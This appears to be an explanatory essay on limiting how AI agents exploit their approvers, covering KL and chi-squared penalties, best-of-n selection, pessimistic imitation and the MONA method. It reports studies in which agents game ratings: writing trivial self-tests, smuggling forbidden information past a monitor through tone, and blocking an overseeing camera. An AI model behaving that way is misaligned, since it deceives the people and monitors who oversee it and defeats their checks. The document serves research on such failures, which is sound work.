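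An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

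With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and a silent teacher tends to get silent students. The agent used much of its budget early to make the first few silences likely. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further empty line used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more scored replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't keep the student silent throughout, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

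GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Pair compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent had fewer nats per token. Even so, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who tracks only the divergence per token would therefore see a reassuringly small number even when the behavior was just as bad or worse. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total divergence.

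They also note that a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing it learned from. This guess is plausible, but they did not measure it.

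The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior with only a small distance penalty. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are simple in general. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that silence is simple but not because it's optimal. In the later conference paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still call current systems too weak to exhibit the theorized failure precisely. The agent also exploited a crude classifier rather than misleading a person. The 10-nat budget was loose compared with the shared example, where guaranteeing at most 1% manipulation required 0.036 nats.

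### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. An invented example has three hypotheses:

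| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an honest report | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Take another day | 10% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Mislead the approver | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 15% |

An ordinary imitator that weighted the three equally would mislead the approver 0.33% of the time, and an optimizer could increase that rate. The pessimistic imitator never misleads the approver, so neither does any agent with a finite KL divergence from it.

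The guarantee depends on keeping the correct hypothesis in the set. While it's there, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people. A setting α controls how many hypotheses are kept. The correct one is never dropped, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times its starting weight. To have a 99% chance of keeping a correct hypothesis that starts with one millionth of the weight, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. Nobody knows that starting weight, so a cautious designer picks a tiny α, which keeps many hypotheses and leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

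The requests become rarer. An earlier result that Cohen and colleagues rely on shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but this still allows many requests. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the sum would be finite, but the agent would still make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an essay on the same approach, describes the extreme case, in which every action has some plausible account of how it ends badly and the agent can't act at all. Adding training data on courses of action that turned out fine rules out some of those accounts.

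*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had applied the idea to an agent's beliefs about the world instead of about people. The paper's agent considers a set of world models and maximizes its expected reward under the worst one. A single parameter controls the size of the set.

No one has tested pessimistic imitation as a base for a language model, because the exact method, like Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute. Training several imitators and taking the minimum is an obvious approximation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis. Networks trained on the same text could easily all miss the same one. The method also limits ability. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but offer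 no way to reach the best possible performance.

The guarantee protects against manipulation only to the extent that the demonstrators avoid it themselves. If the trusted people sometimes flatter their approver, the pessimistic imitator may do so too, and the agent can build on that flattery as it optimizes for approval.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested an easier repair, which is to apply the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens of a text and a high-level summary of it have to look normal. For example, "The teacher says nothing for the whole lesson" would be an odd summary. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether odd summaries get low probabilities.

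### Charging more for large departures

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, so making an action a million times as likely costs only about three times as much per use as making it 100 times as likely. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ² = Σ π(a) × (π(a)/p(a) − 1)

In the heavy-tailed example, the agent that seeks errors above a million has a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100, and would be about the same if it sought errors above a thousand or a billion.

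Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which each have an order. At order 1 the measure is KL divergence, and at order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²). At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio for any action, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps. This puts most of the limits discussed so far on one scale. In the shared example, the same distance of 4.6 nats permits very different amounts of manipulation:

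| Order | Measure | Most manipulation possible at 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL divergence | 57% |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 10% |
| Infinite | Logarithm of the largest ratio | 1% |

The extra protection lowers approval less than one might expect. A chi-squared budget has to be 0.98 to guarantee at most 1% manipulation. If honest ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent can then reach an average approval of about 0.78, compared with 0.58 under the KL budget and 0.995 with the quantilizer.

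Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of higher order keeps the gain in score finite for many heavy-tailed ratings where a KL limit fails. The theorem covers tails that fall off at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to scaling, with θ below 1, so it doesn't cover the heavier 1/t² tail. It limits how far the score can be inflated but doesn't guarantee anything about true worth. They also tested higher-order penalties on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on attacks that used particular tokens to raise the score. Compared with a KL penalty, these penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the approval model's ratings closer to those of a better model.

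Laidlaw and colleagues do give a guarantee about true worth. Let r be the correlation between rating and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [rating gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

If the agent's rating rises by more than the square root term, true reward must have risen too. The proposed repair is to penalize √χ² with a weight proportional to √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. A real improvement still isn't guaranteed, since the agent may find no policy that raises its rating by more than the square root term.

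Rare manipulation makes the correlation r hard to measure. In the version of the shared example used earlier for quantilizers, honest ratings are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the one manipulative proposal in 10,000 is worth 1,000 points less than its rating of 10. The true correlation is only about 0.26, because that single proposal accounts for most of the variance in real worth. But a developer who checked 250 ordinary proposals would have a 97.5% chance of missing it. If they did miss it, they would measure a correlation of 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

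Changing the distance measure doesn't always help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent limited to a distance of 1% can follow the base policy 99% of the time and take the highest-rated action the rest of the time, even if the base policy would never take it. They prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

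A chi-squared penalty should also make it harder to exploit an imitator's uncertainty, though nobody seems to have tested this. If an agent always does something to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. With a chi-squared limit of 99, the agent could do it at most about 1% of the time. However, the penalty would still measure distance from the imitator rather than from the people it imitates, and 1% of the time is a lot for something those people would never do.

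### Comparing situations instead of actions

Small changes in individual actions can add up to a very different outcome. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test tasks, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each of the trained agent's doses was only slightly smaller than the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, over long tasks, almost none of the possible penalties based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

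One proposed repair penalizes differences from the base policy in occupancy, the share of time an agent spends in each combination of situation and action. An assistant that nudges its user toward dependence a little each day would take fairly normal actions and still be penalized, because the base policy's users seldom end up dependent. Kosoy's 2018 penalty follows the same principle but uses the largest ratio between the two policies' occupancies for any situation, which corresponds to a Rényi divergence of infinite order.

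The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
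| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Comparing situations made a large difference in glucose control, where penalties on actions left the agent slightly worse than the base policy. Chi-squared beat KL in every occupancy comparison here, but it was slightly worse than KL for penalties on actions in three of the five tasks. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from using KL to compare only situations and ignore actions. In the chatbot task, chi-squared scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL. That difference is small relative to the variation between KL runs, though chi-squared's results varied less.

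These scores are for the best penalty strength in each case. The researchers could identify that strength only because they could measure true reward in their simulators. A developer who can't measure it would have to choose the strength some other way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

The chatbot row has no occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a model that answers only once. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to diverge as language models had longer conversations and used tools. Switching to occupancy doesn't by itself fix the weakness to heavy tails, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to KL divergence between occupancies. A developer worried about both problems would also need to replace KL divergence with a different measure of distance.

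Occupancy is also harder to calculate. A language model outputs the probability of each token it writes, but no similar output gives how often a policy reaches a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behavior from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancies. They have to keep retraining it as the agent changes, and training pushes the agent toward deviations the discriminator misses. To protect an approver, the discriminator's input must also include information about the approver's state of mind, but in most records a misled approver looks just like a satisfied one.

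## Restricting the search over actions and plans

An agent can't choose a manipulative proposal it never considers. A developer can therefore limit the search without changing the ratings, either by capping how many proposals the agent compares or by controlling how it generates them.

### The number of candidates

Best-of-n, which takes the highest-rated of n draws from the base policy, limits the search directly. If the base policy manipulates with probability p, and the approver rates manipulation above all honest work, the agent manipulates whenever at least one of the n draws is manipulative. The chance of that is

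1 − (1 − p)^n

which is roughly pn while pn is small. The table applies this to the shared example, where p is 1 in 10,000. As in the quantilizer example, honest ratings are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the manipulative proposal is worth 1,000 points less than its rating of 10.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of manipulation | Average rating | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
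| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.9 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.99 | −85 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10.0 | −622 |

The best honest proposal falls short of 10 by 10/(n + 1) on average. The expected loss from manipulation is about pHn, where H is the hidden loss from each manipulative proposal. The sum of these two losses is lowest when n + 1 = √(10/(pH)), so the best n here is 9. If H were only 10 points, the best n would be 99. As with a quantilizer's q, the developer seldom knows enough to find the best n.

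The number of proposals an agent compares also adds up across tasks. An agent that picks the best of 100 proposals in each of 100 tasks has compared 10,000 proposals, so it has a 63% chance of manipulating its approver at least once.

### Choosing n with an imperfect approval model

An approval model can do very well in testing and still have the flaw in the shared example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures an approval model by its mean squared error on the base policy's answers. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and the model gives the manipulative proposal a 1 when its true value is 0 but rates every other proposal correctly. The mean squared error is then only 0.0001, yet best-of-10,000 picks the manipulative proposal 63% of the time.

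Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. With a well-chosen n, it can do as well as any method could, but only if the base policy gives reasonable probability to every answer an ideal policy would give.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the selection strength that gives the highest true reward. Under the paper's assumptions, true reward has a single peak as selection gets stronger, so anyone who can measure true reward can easily find the threshold. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates with a chosen average and approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

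Measuring true reward is the hard part, but selection makes rare manipulation easier to find. In the shared example, 250 ordinary proposals have only a 2.5% chance of including a manipulative one. If the developer checks 250 winners of best-of-100, the chance rises to 92%. Checking winners is therefore an efficient way to look for manipulation, provided that the checker isn't fooled by the same proposals as the approver.

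Another option is soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its rating. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as n grows, this approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, and that for bounded ratings the relative shortfall in average rating shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. With β = 0.2, 100 candidates and ratings of honest proposals spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent manipulates about 0.05% of the time, compared with 1% under ordinary best-of-100. Average approval drops from 0.99 to about 0.80. As with the KL penalty, the protection is weaker when honest proposals get low ratings. If they are all rated 0, manipulation falls only to 0.6%.

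*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives upper bounds on how far ordinary best-of-n and its softened version can fall short of the best policy. The bound for ordinary best-of-n grows with the approval model's largest error on any answer. The softened version has a tighter bound when over-optimization occurs. Softening helped in the paper's experiments when the approval model was weak, although a tighter bound alone doesn't prove better performance.

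Results with robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into movements, with a verifier scoring 75 candidates at a time. The researchers tried four degrees of softening on 60 cases, repeating each ten times. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every kind of verifier error, and they call the benefit modest.

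### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Pessimistic selection lowers the score of candidates whose ratings are uncertain. Huang and colleagues do this with a chi-squared penalty, which they apply by accepting or rejecting candidates as the model generates them. They prove that their method stops getting worse as the number of candidates grows. In tests on grade-school math problems, its accuracy held steady while best-of-n's declined.

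Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that penalty too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers equally, including better ones. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Take the approval model's internal representation of each answer, a list of numbers computed partway through the network.
2. Train a small second network to predict those numbers on ordinary answers from the base policy.
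3. For each new candidate, measure how wrong the prediction is. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those the second network has seen.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the approval score, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the second network only on grade-school math. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

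| Test | Approval score alone | Familiarity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder math | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, using familiarity alone and ignoring the approval model worked best. The penalty clearly detects something useful, but it succeeded partly because the approval model was so bad on those tests.

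The experiment did not involve manipulation. The method should work better against a bizarre attack on the approver than against flattery, which would look familiar because it is common in ordinary answers. It is also safer as a filter on finished answers than as a training reward, which would favor manipulation that looks familiar.

### Drawing proposals or searching for them

All these calculations assume that candidates come from a generator that imitates people. Such a generator writes manipulative proposals about as often as its training data leads it to, and the ratings only affect which proposal is chosen. A search for the highest rating also uses the ratings to decide what to try next, so it moves toward proposals that the approver mistakenly rates highly.

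Suppose a manipulative proposal needs four features, each of which appears independently in one in ten of the base policy's proposals. If the agent samples whole proposals, about one in 10,000 will have all four. If it instead revises a draft one feature at a time and keeps every change that raises the rating, it needs only about 40 tries, ten per feature, as long as each feature raises the rating a little by itself. Revision loses this advantage if only the complete set raises the rating, because the ratings then can't guide the changes. An agent can probably find flattery by gradual revision, since a slightly more flattering answer tends to get a slightly better rating.

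Kwa and colleagues found their highest-scoring text by direct search, and no realistic number of samples from a chat model would have produced it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong essay, warns that a rating function can be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

Statistical methods can correct for the mild, regressional form of Goodhart's law. But the correction depends on a model of how large errors usually are, and a wide enough search can find proposals for which that model is wrong.

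A capable agent may not need trial and error. If it understands its approver, it can work out what that person will overlook and write a proposal that exploits it on the first attempt. A language model could also compare twenty plans in its reasoning and present one, which a cap on n would count as a single candidate. The cap also protects less if earlier training on approval has made the generator more likely to manipulate. If that training had raised the rate of manipulation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, best-of-100 would manipulate 63% of the time.

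### Christiano's defense of full maximization

In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano gives four reasons why an agent could search for the most approved action and still be acceptably safe.

Christiano points out that the approver rates actions rather than outcomes. An agent told to maximize some measured outcome could do so in countless unwanted ways, whereas an approval-seeking agent has to find an action that looks good to someone who is considering its consequences. The agent could still deliberately misunderstand or attack the approver, but he thinks these problems are much easier to deal with. The argument is strong when there are few possible actions. If the agent can only pick one of ten thermostat settings, none of them can contain a misleading argument. But if an action can be a text of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible actions, and the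 approver has to be hard to persuade as well as good at foreseeing consequences.

Christiano also expects the approver to have help from AI systems about as powerful as the agent. They could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections, or argue for a rival proposal while the approver moderates. Suppose these helpers catch 99% of manipulative proposals, which the agent then discards. In the shared example, only one proposal in a million would be both manipulative and undetected. Best-of-10,000 would then manipulate the approver 1% of the time instead of 63%, so the agent could compare 100 times as many candidates at the same risk. But if the agent searches for proposals that its helpers miss, the 99% figure no longer applies.

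The danger is greatest when the agent gains by fooling the helpers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the system's goal. Christiano's helpers influence the rating, so they are more likely to be exploited. In a small example of this, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned a tactic that its filter missed.

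Some attacks would compromise the approval process before anyone could respond, so Christiano proposes that slightly weaker AI systems look for and fix problems in advance. This assumes that a weaker system can find the flaws a stronger one would use, which is reasonable if both draw proposals from the same generator and the weaker system draws far more. If the weaker system has examined a million proposals and the agent draws 100, the chance that the agent's batch contains the most overrated proposal of all is 100 in 1,000,100, or about 0.01%. No such calculation is possible when the agent searches in a way that the weaker system can't.

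The flaws can be hard to fix even when they are known. Liu and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions to warn it about a known trick, and the trick still worked. Highly skilled systems can also be vulnerable. Researchers have trained attackers that reliably beat superhuman Go programs, and further training against such attacks didn't defend the programs effectively. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suspected that this kind of training only patches symptoms.

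Christiano's remaining suggestion is to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. The agent would choose what to think about next based on what its approver would endorse, which would not include looking for ways to deceive people. The small routines at the lowest level would be weaker than the approver, who could control them more easily. This proposal addresses the source of the problem, because the agent would no longer look for the approver's errors. But it requires an approver who can understand the agent's thinking and recognize a harmful search even when the agent spreads it over many innocent-looking steps. For Christiano, the biggest open question is whether approval can plausibly organize an agent's internal behavior.

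He had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximizing approval seemed especially problematic, but he still preferred agents that don't use their ingenuity to exploit users.

### Turner's objection to optimizing a grader

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alexander Turner describes systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. He thinks developers should abandon this design. If the actor's main aim is a high rating, he argues, it will look for plans that fool the grader, even if the developers have built everything as they intended. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

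Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. While he is young, he behaves much the same either way. As he gets smarter, he has a reason to study the weaknesses in her judgment if he cares about what she would judge to be hard work, but not if he cares about working hard.

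The objection applies only to agents that plan around a rating. Training on approval might instead produce a model that cares about the task itself. Turner also accepts that an agent can use a grader without being devoted to it. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing isn't trying to trick their own judgment.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that an agent that doesn't fully maximize will lose a fair competition with another developer's agent that does. He argued that it would therefore be better if safety didn't require giving up maximization. Turner replied that full maximization wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its judgment against the misleading plans its own search finds. He argued that a sensible agent would instead choose which plans to consider.

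Turner's reply is convincing for an agent that suffers from its own mistakes, such as one that overrates a plan to produce diamonds and ends up with fewer of them. But an approval-seeking agent that fools its approver still gets the approval it sought, so it has no such reason to avoid manipulation. Competition may not discourage manipulation either, since the models that sold more in El and Zou's simulations also deceived more.

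Another commenter suggested that practical agents won't always pick the option with the highest estimate anyway, since doing so under uncertainty mostly selects for noise. Dai answered that this changes little when one option scores far above the rest. The earlier calculations for the KL penalty support his answer, since an agent under a weak penalty still manipulates most of the time when only manipulation scores well.

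Another critic questioned whether trying to give an agent good values directly is any safer. The critic argued that developers may also make mistakes with this approach, and that a capable agent with slightly wrong values will pursue results that people dislike. A grader doesn't need every answer in advance, because it can favor plans that help people work out what they want. Turner described the disagreement as one of degree. He estimated that they both thought it hard to get good results from an agent with its own values. For an agent devoted to a grader, he thought it extremely hard and his critic thought it very hard.

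The critic also pressed Turner for a definition. Turner had sketched a planner that repeatedly revises its plan and keeps the changes predicted to yield more diamonds, and the critic thought this looked just like optimizing a grader. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about the exact boundary. His best answer was that an agent trained to produce diamonds would mostly think of plans about diamonds, while one trained to obtain high ratings would readily think of studying the grader.

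If that is right, how an agent generates plans matters more than whether it picks the highest-rated one. Turner's argument is strong against a capable agent that searches a vast space with its approver's reactions in mind, but much weaker against one that compares ten proposals from an imitation of ordinary people. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild when the agent has few possible actions.

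### What a narrow search costs

An agent that compares few proposals will often miss an unusual solution. Suppose the base policy occasionally produces an excellent honest proposal, which the approver rates above ordinary work but below manipulation. The agent delivers such a proposal only if the candidates include at least one and none of them is manipulative. In the table, the rate of manipulation is still 1 in 10,000.

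| How often the base policy finds the solution | Chance that best-of-100 delivers it | Highest chance at any n | Chance of manipulation at that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% (n ≈ 460) | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 72% (n ≈ 2,400) | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 25% (n ≈ 6,900) | 50% |

When the solution is as rare as manipulation, it is chosen at most a quarter of the time, however many candidates are drawn. Drawing more candidates makes both more likely to appear, and a manipulative candidate is chosen over the solution whenever both do.

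Cleverer selection can't entirely escape this. Huang and colleagues define a quantity C, which is how many times more likely a target policy makes its actions than the base policy does, averaged over the target's own actions. If the target always gives one particular answer that the base policy gives once in 10,000 times, C is 10,000. They prove that for any selection method, there is some case in which it falls short of such a target by at least

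¼ × √(C × mean squared error of the ratings)

With the error of 0.0001 from the shared example, the shortfall is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, but only 0.025 for an answer that the base policy gives once in 100 times. An error that is tiny on average can still span the whole scale for a one-in-10,000 proposal, so a high rating alone can't show whether such a proposal is brilliant or manipulative.

Pessimistic selection has a similar drawback, because a brilliant proposal may look as unfamiliar as a manipulative one. Yu and colleagues tested their method on problems with known correct answers, where a good answer doesn't need to be original. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work in research or design, where the best proposal may be one that few people would think of.

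Improving the base policy is usually better than drawing more candidates from it. If training on human demonstrations raises the rate of good solutions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a best-of-100 sample will include one 63% of the time instead of 1%. This works only if the rate of manipulation doesn't rise and someone knows beforehand what good solutions look like.

A wide search is much safer when nobody's opinion decides the result. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. It could safely search that far beyond ordinary play because the rules of Go determine who wins, so no move can win by impressing a judge.

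## Optimizing one step at a time with far-sighted approval

Training can amount to a search over plans even when the agent never compares proposals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its own rating and for all the ratings that follow. If an early action makes later ratings undeservedly high, training makes that action more common. Over many attempts, the agent can learn a manipulative plan that nobody wrote down. Myopic optimization trains each step only on its own rating, so an action earns no credit for raising later ones.

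An agent trained to optimize one step at a time would normally neglect preparation, since an outline brings no reward until someone reads the finished essay. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have the approver forecast how much each step will help with the rest of the task, and base the step's reward on that forecast. They call the combination Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In a post introducing it, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the goal as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies people can predict, even if people can't tell when an agent misbehaves.

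### How each step earns credit

Let Rᵢ be the total rating of step i, meaning the reward for anything the step achieves immediately plus the approver's forecast of its later usefulness. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

Rᵢ + γRᵢ₊₁ + γ²Rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later ratings count. MONA maximizes only

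Rᵢ

In practice, the developer lets the model attempt some tasks and splits each attempt into separate one-step attempts. The developer then applies the usual update, which makes better-rated actions more likely.

The earlier example of the family dinners, with its checklist on Sunday and its order on Monday, shows the difference. Suppose the ratings are as follows:

| Checklist | Rating on Sunday | Rating of the best order on Monday | Total | Real worth of the dinners |
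|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Lax (seven frozen pizzas pass) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

With γ = 1, ordinary training favors the lax checklist because its total is higher. MONA compares only Sunday's ratings, 0.8 for the thorough checklist and 0.6 for the lax one, so it favors the thorough one. This works even if the user doesn't foresee the pizzas, as long as the lax checklist looks slightly worse to them. Under ordinary training, the user would have to rate it more than 0.3 below the thorough one to outweigh Monday's gain. Lowering γ below two thirds would also fix this case, but a larger false rating on Monday would require an even smaller γ.

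MONA gives much less protection if the user sees no difference between the checklists. If both got 0.7, training would favor neither, and the result would depend on which kind the assistant already tended to write. If the user preferred the lax checklist because it was shorter, MONA would train the assistant to write it.

The proof that MONA removes the incentive to control later ratings uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to a quantity training maximizes. Every later situation and rating lies on such a path under ordinary training, but under MONA all the paths end at the current rating.

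Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behavior. An agent could take the first step of a manipulative strategy because that step looks good for some other reason, and then exploit the resulting situation. They consider stumbling on a manipulative strategy much less dangerous than optimizing for one, which seems right for strategies that need many unusual steps. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always earn more, using a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

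### Experiments with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, and used the same ratings for both methods in the two settings with language models. In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness, but the researchers didn't instruct it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The model was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

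After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but the ordinarily trained agent was already writing narrower tests. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary agents earned more reward from their own tests but did worse than MONA agents on hidden, high-quality tests.

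In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since they are correct and should get full marks. Lindner answered that if tests were rated only for correctness, training would not discourage trivial ones, and the model would probably keep its initial habit of writing better ones. He thought the model rating the tests had also favored comprehensive ones without being told to, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Because both methods used the same rater, the experiment is good evidence that credit from later steps caused the cheating, but weaker evidence that MONA would work with a rater that didn't favor comprehensive tests.

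The loan task gave an agent a reason to hide information from a monitor. The agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application after reading only its own summary. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the decision earned 1 point if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't. The researchers built the records so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and every English one didn't, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

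The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although the monitor penalized both agents by less than 0.002 points. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Across five runs, switching nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged.

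The monitor didn't cause this secrecy. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The result is still a warning that an agent trained against a monitor can learn to earn the monitor's approval without changing what it does. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner misses it. They argue that MONA wouldn't teach this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the approver.

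The camera task takes place on a grid of 16 squares, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An attempt lasts at most 50 moves, so the penalties total at most half a point and pushing in the second box always raises the score. To produce the approver's forecasts, the researchers calculated the future value of each move for an agent that behaved as intended.

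With these forecasts, MONA never learned to block the camera in the main experiment, while agents that optimized over more steps did. MONA was also used to train a neural network that started out always blocking the camera, and it stopped this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. This shows that MONA can remove a manipulative strategy as well as make one harder for an agent to discover.

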